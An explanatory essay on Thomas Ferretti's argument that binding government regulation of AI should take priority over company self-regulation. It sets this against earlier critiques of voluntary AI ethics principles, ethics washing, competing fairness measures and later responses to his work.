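# Thomas Ferretti in the debate over AI ethics principles and binding regulation

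## Why did critics say that voluntary AI ethics principles were not enough?

Thomas Ferretti is a philosopher at the University of Greenwich. In "An Institutionalist Approach to AI Ethics" (online 2021, print 2022), he argues that binding government regulation of artificial intelligence should take priority over the rules that AI companies set for themselves. Before it appeared, companies, ministries and professional bodies had published dozens of ethical codes for AI, and several scholars had responded that such codes would change little on their own. Those scholars wrote mostly between 2018 and 2020, so their findings describe the field before the European Union's AI Act.

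AI ethics principles are general statements of values, such as fairness or transparency, meant to guide how people build and use AI. Self-regulation means rules that a company or an industry sets for itself and is responsible for enforcing, though it may not enforce them. Soft law is a wider term for all guidelines, codes and standards that carry no legal penalty, whether a company or a government writes them. Ferretti says governments should provide what he calls hard regulation, which means binding legal rules backed by penalties. Google's 2018 AI principles were soft law and a step in self-regulation, so no regulator could fine the company merely for departing from them.

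Most of the early documents came out within about three years. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched worldwide for ethical guidelines on AI and found 84, of which 88% dated from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had produced one of its own. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty to do no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in six. No principle appeared in all of them. Later counts were higher. The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch had 167 guidelines in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* by April 2020, and Corrêa (2023), in *Worldwide AI Ethics*, summarised a review of 200.

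### What medicine has and AI development lacked

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt (2019) argued that ethical principles in medicine depend on many supporting institutions and practices, which AI development mostly lacked. Many of the new lists of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. Medicine also has the longest and best-studied record of using ethical principles. Mittelstadt thought it was a mistake to expect the same approach to work for AI on these grounds.

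Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health. Law and professional codes turn that aim into a fiduciary duty, a duty to put another person's interests ahead of one's own. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their companies owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and the people whom a system scores or sorts may want something quite different from what its buyers want. When principles conflict in a hospital, the parties can look for a balance together, but Mittelstadt argued that in AI development they compete over it. Hospitals also have budgets to meet, and private firms develop many new therapies, but he argued that strict regulation stops these pressures from overriding the patient's interests and that AI had no comparable framework in 2019. The contrast he drew therefore depends partly on law as well as on shared values.

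Medicine, too, has a long history of failures to learn from. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the atrocities of Nazi doctors, and the Belmont Report of 1978, which set out principles for research on human subjects, followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. The American Medical Association first issued a code in 1847 and has since revised it into a highly detailed document. The codes of the two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and abstract by comparison. A word like "harm" gives practitioners little guidance until past cases have shown what it covers. That is harder to establish in AI, because developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams on systems that no single member fully understands, and may never learn how their choices affected people.

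Doctors facing a hard case seldom reason directly from the four principles of medical ethics. They apply them through hospital policies, ethics committee precedents and licensing board rulings. AI developers had no tested equivalent. Researchers had devised methods for designing technology with values in mind, but they had mostly tried them in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker. Mittelstadt added that people who agree on a principle may still disagree about the requirements derived from it. Turning "fairness" into a norm for lenders, and then that norm into a line in a software specification, involves a new choice at each step, and each choice needs its own defence.

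Philosophers call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that reasonable people hold conflicting accounts of it that rest on their wider moral and political views. In the 2025 paper *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Emanuele Ratti describes a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called the program discriminatory, and Northpointe, the company behind it, denied this. They used different measures of fairness. Northpointe relied on calibration, which requires a given risk score to correspond to the same rate of reoffending in every group. ProPublica relied on predictive equality, which requires that people who do not reoffend have the same chance of being wrongly labelled "high-risk" whatever their group.

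A program can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose it labels 50 of 100 defendants in one group high-risk and 50 low-risk, and in another group of 100 it labels 20 high-risk and 80 low-risk. In both groups, 80% of the high-risk people and 20% of the low-risk people go on to reoffend. The program satisfies calibration because each label means the same thing in both groups. But among people who do not reoffend, it wrongly labeled 10 of 50 high-risk in the first group, or 20%, and 4 of 68 in the second, or about 6%. Because these rates differ so much, it badly fails predictive equality. Two companies could therefore sincerely sign the same promise to build fair AI and then build to these two incompatible specifications.

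There were similar disagreements over other principles. Jobin and colleagues found that, in documents on transparency, proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit groups, while private companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Both approaches were called transparency, but accepting an outside auditor is very different for a company from using an internal software tool. Mittelstadt concluded that the apparent consensus was a compromise on wording, and that the real disagreements would surface only when someone tried to apply the principles.

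AI developers also faced weaker penalties than doctors for breaking ethical rules. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise. The ACM can expel a member who breaches its code, but software engineers in most countries need no licence, so the member can keep working. Laws did bind AI developers on some matters, especially data protection. On others, a company could improve its reputation at no expense by signing a code with no enforceable duties.

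Medicine took more than a century to build its safeguards, and built several of them only after disasters, so their absence from a field as young as AI in 2019 does not prove that AI can never have them. Mittelstadt accepted that AI could acquire stronger professional and legal accountability, but he thought this unlikely in the near term because earlier proposals to license computing professionals had mostly failed.

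### What the guidelines covered and what they left out

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Thilo Hagendorff (2020) read fewer documents, 22 guidelines in all, but read them more closely. He searched Google and five scholarly databases for terms such as "AI ethics" and "AI principles", followed the first 25 results of each search, checked their references, and added three documents from AlgorithmWatch's list. He excluded documents that were more than five years old or not in English, and most that were purely national in scope, though he kept official texts from the EU, the United States and China. He also excluded most corporate policies, but kept the well-known short lists from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind, OpenAI and IBM.

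Privacy appeared in 18 of the guidelines, fairness in 18 and accountability in 17. Transparency, safety and the common good each appeared in 16. Only three covered the protection of whistleblowers, and two covered the hidden costs of AI, by which Hagendorff meant things like energy use and the low-paid workers who label training data. Hardly any dealt with political abuse such as automated propaganda. Only two, the Montréal Declaration and a 2019 report from the AI Now Institute, explicitly addressed democratic control of AI. None mentioned industry money in university research. Hagendorff also noted that the guidelines left out artificial general intelligence, but he excused this because he considered the technology purely speculative, a view typical of the time.

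He found that the most frequent values were those for which engineers already had, or were developing, technical fixes: privacy-preserving methods, toolkits for measuring bias, and explainability software. The guidelines mostly leave out questions that have no such fix, such as who should control the technology and whether anyone should build a given system at all. Four of the 22 documents are successive reports from AI Now and two are versions of a single IEEE document, so the sample has fewer independent sources than its size suggests. The pattern is still clear, and it supports a complaint that Mittelstadt had also made, that the guidelines treated political questions as design problems.

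### Did the guidelines change what developers do?

Hagendorff asked whether ethical guidelines affect decisions in AI development and concluded that they mostly do not. His main empirical support is an experiment that McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professionals and asked each to imagine joining a fictional company as a lead developer. They told about half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM Code of Ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short descriptions of dilemmas at work and, for each, chose between two courses of action or answered "unsure". The researchers found no statistically significant difference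 between the two groups on any dilemma, for students or professionals.

Hagendorff concluded from this that codes have almost no effect, but the experiment does not support so strong a conclusion. The control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the study compared a specific code with a general exhortation and offers little evidence about how a code compares with no guidance at all. Some vignettes left little room for improvement. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive or stay late at the office, and 32 of the 34 students without the code already chose to stay late. Participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would actually do, and McNamara and colleagues said that a larger sample might have revealed an effect. They also cited six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices when a code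 was present, and two that found no effect. The code they tested covers computing in general and is not an AI guideline.

One side result is more encouraging. A vignette modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal asked whether participants would write software to cheat a test. None of the nineteen students who recognised the news story behind it would have written the cheat, while students who did not mention the story were significantly more willing to do so. Remembering the scandal seems to have influenced students' decisions when the code of ethics did not, which fits Mittelstadt's point about medicine's history rather well. However, students who follow such news may simply differ from those who don't.

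Better evidence comes from a meta-analysis, a pooling of many earlier studies, that Mittelstadt cited. It found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work, but that codes did have an effect where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. This suggests that codes fail when they are not enforced, and in 2020 nearly all AI guidelines were unenforced. Haas and Gießler (2020), in *In the realm of paper tigers*, reported for AlgorithmWatch that only a fraction of more than 160 guidelines had the necessary enforcement mechanisms. CEPIS's *Analysis calls for practical approach to regulate ethical aspects of AI* gives that study's figure as ten.

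Hagendorff argued that companies leave their own codes unenforced for economic reasons. Firms race to sell AI products, speed counts for more than reflection, and engineers have neither the training nor the standing to raise ethical objections. He borrowed the sociologist Ulrich Beck's comparison of ethics to a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. He allowed for exceptions, such as Google's withdrawal from Maven, a military AI project, after its employees protested. But Google may have acted as much to protect its reputation as out of conscience, in which case the episode also fits the economic explanation.

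### What the critics proposed

Neither writer wanted to abandon ethics. Mittelstadt made five proposals. He called for binding and highly visible accountability structures within organisations and across sectors, along with ethical review, documentation of models and datasets, and independent audits. He wanted companies to open their development work to outside researchers, who could build up a stock of cases and precedents like medicine's. He suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with facial recognition for the police, because he found it odd that states license professionals who serve the public but not the developers of systems meant to replace those professionals' judgement. He wanted critics to look beyond individual engineers to the organisations and business models that constrain them. He also thought everyone should treat ethics as a continuing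 process of argument that no technical fix could settle. At least two of these proposals, the licences and the binding structures, would need government backing. Mittelstadt said that without a fundamental shift in regulation, putting principles into practice would remain a competitive process.

Hagendorff wanted ethicists to engage much more closely with the technology, and cited as a model a proposal for standard datasheets that record how a dataset was created and what it is good for. Above all, he wanted to add virtue ethics, which starts from character rather than rules, so that developers would cultivate honesty, courage and a sense of responsibility, including the courage to refuse work. He gave only one paragraph, near the end, to legal rules, independent audits, bodies to hear complaints and compensate people for harm, and more ethics teaching at universities, and remarked that hardly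 any of these demands had yet been met.

If commercial pressure overrides written principles, it would probably override the good character of the people under that pressure too. A company can still replace an engineer who has the courage to refuse a task with one who doesn't. Hagendorff's diagnosis seems to make the legal measures more urgent than the virtues, but he gives most of the space to the virtues.

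### Ethics washing and ethics bashing

A harsher criticism is that voluntary principles can serve as ethics washing, which means using ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible while avoiding real constraint or regulation. Ben Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the phrase to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge that May, and writes that "'ethics' is the new 'industry self-regulation.'" He argues that policymakers agree something must be done about technology but cannot agree on what, so ethics becomes an easy option that looks like action but binds nobody.

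Wagner gave two main examples. The first was a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory, who repeatedly stressed at a conference how ethically the company behaved. The company had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that. The second was the European Commission, which had announced that it would draft ethics guidelines for AI based on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call for the implementation of these rights if they already existed. When a right is turned into an ethical guideline, a company can choose whether to honour it, and a citizen cannot use the guideline to sue a company that ignores it.

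Hagendorff and Mittelstadt both repeated the claim that voluntary codes give lawmakers a reason to hold back. Neither identifies a particular law that a code delayed or stopped, so this criticism rests on a plausible inference about incentives. It is easier to show that self-regulation lasts only as long as the company wants it to. In their 2023 chapter *Uses and Abuses of AI Ethics*, Frank and Klincewicz note that Google eliminated its AI ethics board in April 2019 and that Microsoft disbanded its "Ethics and Society" team in March 2023. AlgorithmWatch argued that a public promise has some value because employees, campaigners and academics can hold a company to it, but that a company that sets up no governance mechanism must expect people to assume the promise is window-dressing until it proves otherwise.

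In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Elettra Bietti (2020) agreed that ethics washing was on the rise but warned against overreacting to it. She uses "ethics bashing" to describe the habit of reducing moral philosophy to the ethics boards and self-governance schemes that companies set up in its name. People who do this come to see ethics as a communications strategy, a rival to political organising, or ivory-tower talk about problems that need practical answers. Bietti holds that ethics is a mode of inquiry for weighing competing policies, and that it favours no particular scheme of governance in advance. This seems right, and critics of self-regulation rely on it, because their claim that a company should not set the rules for its own conduct is itself a moral claim that they have to argue for.

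Her warning does little to weaken Wagner's argument, however, because his criticism would not apply to an ethics programme that met all six of his conditions. He distinguished thin approaches to ethics from thick ones and listed what an approach needed to be taken seriously: early participation by outsiders, independent external oversight, openness about how decisions are made, a stable, justified list of standards, no substitution of ethics for fundamental rights, and a clear statement of what happens when the commitments conflict with the law. He thought that DeepMind and the Commission both fell short on many of these.

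Ratti defended principles after Ferretti's article appeared, using a different argument. He thinks critics often judge one kind of AI ethics by the aims of another. "Ethics and AI", which includes the lists of principles, means judging the goals and outputs of AI systems against values that society already has. "Ethics in AI" means trying to build values into the data and the model. "Ethics of AI" is the study of how AI systems and human practices such as medicine or teaching reshape each other. His main target is Luke Munn, who in 2023 described AI ethics principles as meaningless and toothless. Ratti replies that a rule settles a question, whereas principles have to be weighed against each other, much as judges and legislators work from the broad terms of a constitution. Each community must turn principles into detailed standards. In his view, critics who complain that principles contain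 no design instructions are asking "ethics and AI" for what only "ethics in AI" is meant to provide.

This is a good answer to the complaint of vagueness, and it weakens Hagendorff's objection that the guidelines contain almost no technical detail. It is less effective against Mittelstadt's argument, because he never expected principles to be enough by themselves. He argued that AI development lacked the boards, committees and courts that weigh principles in medicine. Ratti agrees with him that the comparison between the two professions is dubious, and bases the principles on a morality common to everyone instead. Ratti also concedes that ethicists inside companies struggle to persuade colleagues to accept any constraint that would reduce profit. He lists the lack of consequences for non-compliance among Munn's complaints, which he calls misplaced, but his replies address only how general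 the principles are and how anyone could apply them.

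## What does Ferretti argue, and what does he add to those critics?

Ferretti, a senior lecturer in ethics and sustainable business, came to AI from political philosophy. According to the University of Greenwich, his 2016 doctoral dissertation was on theories of justice, economic inequality and worker cooperatives. His argument about AI companies starts from the American philosopher John Rawls's account of justice, and several of his other papers are also about Rawls.

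Mittelstadt and Hagendorff mainly asked why voluntary principles fail to change what companies do. Ferretti asks who in a society should be responsible for making sure AI is used justly, a question that would remain even if voluntary principles worked.

### The division of moral labor

Rawls held that principles of justice apply first of all to the basic structure of society, the major institutions that shape people's rights and opportunities, such as the constitution, the courts, the tax system and property law. Governments secure justice through these institutions. Individuals and businesses have the lighter task of mainly upholding just institutions and following their rules, by voting, paying taxes and stopping at red lights. An employer and a job applicant can therefore bargain over a wage without working out how the deal will affect inequality across the country, as long as taxes and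 benefits correct the overall pattern. Rawls wrote that people can get on with their lives knowing that elsewhere "the necessary corrections to preserve background justice are being made".

Philosophers call this arrangement the division of moral labor. Samuel Scheffler, another American philosopher, described it as "a strategy for accommodating diverse values". People in a free society hold different moral beliefs, so they need common rules that they can settle together and within which they can each live by their own convictions. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* applies the idea outside economic justice, to research that could serve both good and harmful ends. Under this division, governments or expert bodies would assess the uses, and scientists would be free to pursue scientific goals within the resulting rules.

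Two well-known objections bear directly on companies. Liam Murphy argued in 1999 that institutions and people should answer to the same basic principles, because institutions are only a means of achieving justice. Suppose a rich woman under an unjust government can either fund a campaign for tax reform that will probably fail or give the money directly to people in poverty. Murphy thought that if the gift would do more, she has no reason to favour the campaign merely because it aims at institutions. Onora O'Neill objected in 2001 to the assumption that states are always the right agents of justice. Some states are too weak to protect their citizens and others are themselves a source of injustice. In such places, a multinational company or a charity may be able to do things the state can't or won't.

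In *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, a 2021 Justice Everywhere blog post about his article, Ferretti mentions both philosophers and replies that three arguments for the division of labor remain convincing. In his view, governments have more legitimacy than private agents, can secure compliance more safely and reliably, and can coordinate better. He writes that private agents who pursue the same goals by inferior means will "delay justice at best and sustain injustice at worst". His answer to Murphy is, in effect, that direct action usually achieves less than it seems to, which is partly an empirical claim and could be false in a particular case. He concedes more to O'Neill, because he accepts that private agents' duties change when governments fail.

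### Legitimacy and the Facebook case

In his argument from legitimacy, Ferretti says that because people disagree about what justice requires of AI, the principles that govern it need the backing of a legitimate democratic process. He also argues that governments can provide such a process, and can make their decisions public and answer for them, better than companies can. He concludes that governments have the stronger claim to decide which principles apply.

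Ferretti illustrates this with content moderation on Facebook. The company uses neural networks to classify every post and picture, and the system then shows it or removes it as terrorist propaganda, fake news, harassment or hate speech. *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* (Feerst, 2022) quotes the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, telling a congressional hearing in March 2021 that AI carried out more than 95% of its hate-speech removals. That figure covers only removed posts, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech the system missed or how often it removed something by mistake.

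Almost everyone wants terrorist recruitment videos taken down, but people disagree about posts such as one claiming that immigrants from a certain country commit more crimes than other people. Some readers would call it hate speech, and others would call it a contribution, perhaps a mistaken one, to a debate about immigration. Engineers can't train a classifier to handle such posts until somebody decides how to label them. If Facebook's staff decide, they settle the matter for a vast number of users who reasonably disagree about it and cannot vote them out. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would only apply the company's answer more consistently. Ferretti worries that a platform with so much power to amplify or suppress speech could undermine free speech by removing posts that many people consider harmless.

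He concludes that legitimate procedures should "perhaps" select Facebook's moderation principles, and his hesitation seems right. A government that can define hate speech can also use the definition against its critics, and in the United States the First Amendment would prevent Congress from ordering Facebook to remove much of what it takes down now. Facebook also operates in many countries, so no single electorate could authorise one set of rules for all its users. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by regulating procedure. It could require platforms to publish their rules, give reasons for removals and hear appeals, while leaving them some choice about content.

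In September 2019 Facebook announced an independent Oversight Board with the power to make binding decisions on content moderation, as GovAI's *The Design of Facebook's Oversight Board* recounts. The board can overrule the company in particular cases, which most of the ethics bodies that Wagner and others criticised could not do. But Facebook chose to create the board and gave it its authority, so by the standard of Ferretti's argument it is still self-regulation.

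Users may not see it that way. In a survey on Facebook's moderation, the research institute Stanford HAI found that people considered panels of experts more legitimate than paid contractors, algorithms or "digital juries". The survey measured what people accept, while Ferretti's argument is about who is entitled to decide. Still, defenders of democratic procedures should probably be troubled that people ranked juries below experts.

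Ferretti cannot justify hard regulation on grounds of legitimacy alone, because a fair and open consultation can end in soft law. In a July 2021 post for the LSE Business Review, he called for decision procedures that everyone could agree on, and gave as examples the consultations led by UNESCO, the Montréal Declaration and government initiatives in Britain, Canada and Europe. The Montréal Declaration, which is one of the guidelines that Hagendorff reviewed, carries no penalties. Ferretti therefore needs his argument about compliance to show that the results of such consultations should bind companies.

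### Stable compliance and coordination

The premises of this argument are that people need to be able to rely on companies to follow the principles, and that governments have safer means of coercion to ensure that they can. Ferretti's example is privacy. AI makes it easier to analyse and exploit large sets of sensitive data such as medical records, and a patient whose records have leaked gains little from a company's promise to do better. If protection has to be dependable, a promise that the company can withdraw is not enough, and the rule should be a law.

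Competition weakens the promise further. *Language Models as a Challenge for Business Ethics* presents the work of the German philosopher and economist Karl Homann, who argued that ethical demands on single companies remain fragile when rivals can avoid the costs. If two firms sell advertising and one stops tracking where its users go, its adverts become less valuable and advertisers move to the firm that still collects the data. A law that binds both firms removes this disadvantage, but only if a regulator has the money and staff to catch offenders. An unenforced privacy law has much the same weakness as a code of ethics.

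The third argument is about efficiency. Justice requires a response to the way AI distributes gains and losses across society, but no single company can organise one, because it lacks the information and the power to coordinate everyone else. Governments can do this better, so they should take the lead. In his LSE post, Ferretti explains that automation lowers prices, so customers have more to spend in other sectors, which creates new demand for work. Writing before ChatGPT, he thought fears of a jobless society were unwarranted, but he expected some people to lose out and wanted governments to provide unemployment benefits, retraining and public investment.

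A company that automates its call centre can retrain its own staff, but it will probably never meet the people who lose their jobs when a competitor can't match its new prices. It also can't tax the firms that gained to help those workers. The argument does not depend on Ferretti's optimism about jobs, and larger job losses would make it stronger.

Ferretti's third argument, about information, is easier to dispute. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, agree that relying too much on self-regulation fails to hold AI companies accountable to democratic demands, but they say that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements. They propose that governments require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. A labour ministry may know far more than AI companies about who is out of work, but far less about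 how a model behaves. So Ferretti's argument is stronger for the distribution of jobs and income than for technical safety standards, where governments depend on what companies tell them.

### What companies owe when the law is missing

In *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics* (2021), Ferretti concludes that hard regulation by governments will often be the best way to make sure that AI develops ethically, but he says this holds "in principle (if not yet in practice)". He is comparing what governments could do under suitable conditions with what companies could do, and he doesn't claim that every existing government would regulate AI better than every existing company. An incompetent regulator therefore doesn't refute his view, nor can anyone use it to show that a particular government deserves trust.

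Ferretti argues that companies should obey the law where it is adequate. Where government is unfair, absent or ineffective, he speaks of "justice failure", a phrase already used in business ethics and modelled on "market failure". Obeying the law is then no longer enough, and private agents should take on more responsibility for justice. Their first-best strategy is to improve public institutions. Companies should help make governments more legitimate where they fall short, support the rapid adoption of binding laws for the whole industry, and give lawmakers the information they need to update the rules. For instance, a company might develop a safety standard and then ask parliament to impose it on everyone, including its competitors. Self-regulation is the second-best strategy, permissible only when the first is not possible.

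Read strictly, that last condition is too demanding. A law can take years to pass, and a company already using software to sort job applicants has to decide how to treat them in the meantime. It would be perverse to forbid the company to test that software for bias because it could still lobby for a law. Ferretti himself writes that until governments update their regulations, businesses seem to have no choice but to regulate themselves. The sensible reading is that a company may adopt its own rules in the meantime but may not offer them as a substitute for law or use them to delay one.

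The interim may also be very long. *Tech Ethics Through Trust Auditing* describes the "pacing problem", the tendency of regulation to lag behind the ethical issues that new technology raises. If the law on AI is always some years out of date, then the industry will usually face the "absent" kind of justice failure, and companies will often be following the second-best strategy. Ferretti's order of priority still affects what they should do in the meantime. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) is more relaxed, and welcomes self-regulation where a public agency is unlikely to be effective and a company's own rules can bring real improvements. Ferretti would add that the company must first have tried to make the public agency effective.

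Some companies have asked for laws. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) reports that Microsoft called for government regulation of facial recognition and described self-regulation as an inadequate substitute for decisions by the public and its representatives. This is very close to Ferretti's first-best strategy. But a company that meets lawmakers to ask for regulation can also use those meetings to obtain a weak law, or one that only a large firm can afford to obey. Governments can't avoid this risk by refusing to meet companies, because they need the industry's technical knowledge. A company's duty to help build regulation therefore has to include giving lawmakers information that hurts its own case, which is a lot to expect from the firms Hagendorff described.

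### The company that keeps its promises

Ferretti agrees with much of what the earlier critics say. He adds least on compliance, where his argument largely overlaps with Mittelstadt's point that developers lack enforceable duties and Hagendorff's that commercial pressure overrides ethics. Both of them drew on evidence about how ethics codes work in practice, while Ferretti's argument is mainly a philosophical argument about who should do what.

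Ferretti and these critics differ more on the place of law. Mittelstadt treated binding rules as one part of a wider programme, and Hagendorff put most of his hope in the character of developers. Ferretti ranks law first, with self-regulation as the fallback, and gives a general reason for this ranking. He also assigns companies the political task of helping lawmakers write the rules that will bind them.

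Mittelstadt took moral disagreement over the meaning of fairness as a sign that the consensus on principles was superficial. Ferretti infers from the same disagreement that society needs a legitimate way to reach a decision. Hagendorff came close to this point when he noted how few guidelines addressed democratic control of AI, but he recorded it as one omission among many.

An imaginary lender promises to treat applicants fairly and defines fairness as calibration, so that a given credit score corresponds to the same risk in every group. It writes the definition into its software, pays independent auditors, publishes their reports and compensates anyone it treats in breach of the rule. It does all this for twenty years. Neither the complaint that codes are vague and unenforced nor the charge of ethics washing applies to this company.

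Some applicants would still have preferred predictive equality, the measure that ProPublica applied to COMPAS. The lender chose between two defensible ideas of fairness for people who had no say. Complying perfectly would make its choice more effective, but would not give it any more authority to choose. This question of authority is Ferretti's main addition to the earlier criticism, because it applies to sincere companies as well as hypocritical ones.

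*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) describes a study in which researchers coded AI ethics documents by how openly they were drafted. About three-quarters of the public-sector documents came from an open or partly open process, against less than a quarter of the private-sector ones. Openness is not the same as democratic authority, since a ministry can hold a consultation and ignore the replies, but a company that drafts its principles in private has neither openness nor democratic authority.

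But the argument needs a limit. Companies make many decisions without a vote, such as what to sell and whom to hire, and newspapers choose which letters to print, yet nobody thinks each of these decisions needs a statute. Ferretti's examples concern free speech, privacy and the distribution of income, where a company's decision affects basic rights or the prospects of large numbers of people. That description clearly covers Facebook's rules on political speech but not a small forum's ban on swearing, and many cases fall between the two.

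### Why rules for AI may not be enough

In a later article, *Value alignment without institutional change cannot prevent the societal risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Ferretti turns from companies to the societies that use their products. Value alignment is the effort to make AI systems operate in line with a society's values. He argues that it cannot deal with many of AI's social risks by itself, because a technology's effects depend heavily on the basic structure of the society around it, and the same system will have different effects under different institutions. In many cases, he writes, AI reveals and amplifies an existing weakness rather than creating a new problem.

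The policies in his LSE post illustrate what Ferretti means when he says that reform must sometimes reach seemingly unrelated institutions. Insurers in two countries might buy the same claims-processing software, and it might work exactly as its makers and buyers intended. In the first country, the clerks who lose their jobs receive decent unemployment benefits and a place on a retraining course. In the second, they receive neither and also lose their health cover. Engineers could align the software more closely with human values without helping the clerks in the second country, and a law on AI transparency would not help them either. They need changes to unemployment insurance and health care, which people would not normally call AI policy.

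This widens the task that his earlier article gave to governments. It also makes the task harder, since a country with weak background institutions may have a weak AI regulator for the same reasons. Ferretti offers his approach as a complement to value alignment because some harms come from the AI system itself. For example, a diagnostic program that misses tumours needs to be fixed however generous the welfare state is.

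Other followers of Rawls give AI itself a more central place in their accounts of justice. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the basic structure is partly made of technical systems and that AI increasingly shapes how they work. Principles of justice therefore apply directly to an AI system that, say, helps decide who receives welfare payments, and the system must meet a standard of public justification. Lechterman, in *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, contrasts this with the more traditional view that principles of justice apply to the background rules and affect the technology only through those rules. A company that tries to apply these principles directly, by regulating itself in the name of justice or democracy, may even be privatising a public responsibility.

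## How has his article been received, and who disagrees?

Few scholars seem to have published arguments about Ferretti's article. The debate over self-regulation has continued since 2021, but mostly without reference to him. Suzana Alpsancar of Paderborn University wrote on nearly the same subject in *What is AI Ethics?* (2023), arguing that ethics as industry self-regulation cannot give AI development any real direction, partly because no regulatory framework supports it. She cites more than a hundred works, including some by Mittelstadt, Hagendorff and Wagner, but none by Ferretti.

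One reference list is weak evidence about a paper's influence, but the omission is striking because she comes close to his argument from legitimacy. She notes that self-regulation in a democracy means that a people makes its own laws, whereas in the technology industry it means that companies make the rules and others have to live with them. Borrowing a comparison from the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, she adds that citizens can help make a law, break it when they have good reason, and challenge it in court, but users can seldom do any of these things with the rules that engineers build into a product.

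### The 2022 symposium

The clearest direct response comes from Mathias Risse, a Harvard philosopher and the guest editor of the symposium in which *Moral Philosophy and Politics* published the article. He discusses it in two paragraphs of his introduction. He writes that the EU regulates technology heavily, the United States leaves much of the thinking to companies, China's government co-opts its industry, and international bodies issue non-binding guidelines. In that context, he accurately restates Ferretti's thesis that governments are often best placed to secure justice, at least in principle, so private agents should prioritize helping governments regulate.

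Risse then makes an exception, writing that self-regulation is the only option where a government is "incapable or unwilling" to take on the task. This is looser than Ferretti's ranking in his Justice Everywhere post, which puts self-regulation second to improving the government. On Risse's wording, a company that sees parliament has no interest in AI could write its own code of conduct without first pressing for a law. The difference matters because legislatures are often unwilling to regulate, and companies can help keep them unwilling.

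In his editor's introduction, Risse questions some of the other articles in the symposium but raises no objection to Ferretti's. Such introductions mainly present the articles, so the lack of an objection is weak evidence that Ferretti's argument succeeds.

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal's article in the same issue is a companion piece rather than a reply. They consider the whole world, while Ferretti mostly considers one society. As Risse summarises them, they think current arrangements are unlikely to make the global governance of AI even minimally democratic and fair. They set out what a full theory of how to achieve this has to cover, without offering one themselves. It has to address how democratic values fit together, how bodies with democratic authorisation relate to bodies that only carry out a mandate, and how making law differs from making policy. They also want regulation to address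 AI's indirect effects on who gains and loses, and they call for a broad review of political and economic institutions.

They are close to Ferretti on that last point, especially to his 2024 article, but they expose a difficulty for him on democracy. His argument from legitimacy works best when the people who live under a rule can also vote on it. Suppose a parliament decides, after a proper debate, what chatbots may tell users about elections, and a developer finds it cheaper to sell one version worldwide. Users in other countries then live under a foreign parliament's rule. For them this is only a little better than a rule from the company, since the parliament at least answers to its own voters. Ferretti can reply that each country should legislate for itself and that treaties could coordinate the results. But a small country has little leverage over a foreign developer, and the bodies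 that negotiate treaties are further from voters than a national parliament is.

### Inside the company and inside the model

Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), two philosophers at McGill University, have since defended a view that sounds almost identical to Ferretti's. In *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, they propose a "two-pronged institutionalist approach to AI ethics". Their abstract does not name Ferretti, so this is best read as a parallel argument.

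First, they think AI ethics should prioritise how a company makes decisions over teaching principles to its staff. This puts them at odds with Hagendorff, who hopes for virtuous developers. If an engineer discovers a week before launch that a hiring program rejects older applicants, it matters less whether she has absorbed a code of ethics than whether she can report the problem to someone who can delay the launch.

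The second prong is binding law, which they say motivates organisations to set up such procedures and helps to settle what broad principles mean. They add that even the promising methods for putting principles into practice need legal backing to be effective.

Ferretti agrees with Maclure and Morin-Martel that law is necessary, but his argument from legitimacy would still apply to a company that had excellent procedures and every intention of keeping them. In that case, their argument from motivation would be much weaker. Their second reason would hold up better, though a statute can be vague too. A law that only tells lenders to be "fair" leaves regulators and judges to decide what fairness requires.

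They improve on Ferretti by considering how decisions are made inside a company. He mostly treats a business as a single agent that obeys the law, lobbies for a better one or regulates itself. But a legal duty to test for bias will achieve little if the people who run the tests have no say over what the company releases. Ferretti could accept this without giving up any of his argument.

Lechterman questions the division of moral labor itself, arguing that it needs "at best, a major upgrade, and at worst, a new operating system" to cope with AI. Theorists who want principles of justice to apply directly to AI think that the large general-purpose models that other products depend on should promote equality, or that the models' developers should build public input into the training. Lechterman's abstract does not mention Ferretti either, but Ferretti plainly starts from the traditional view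 that justice is first a matter for background institutions.

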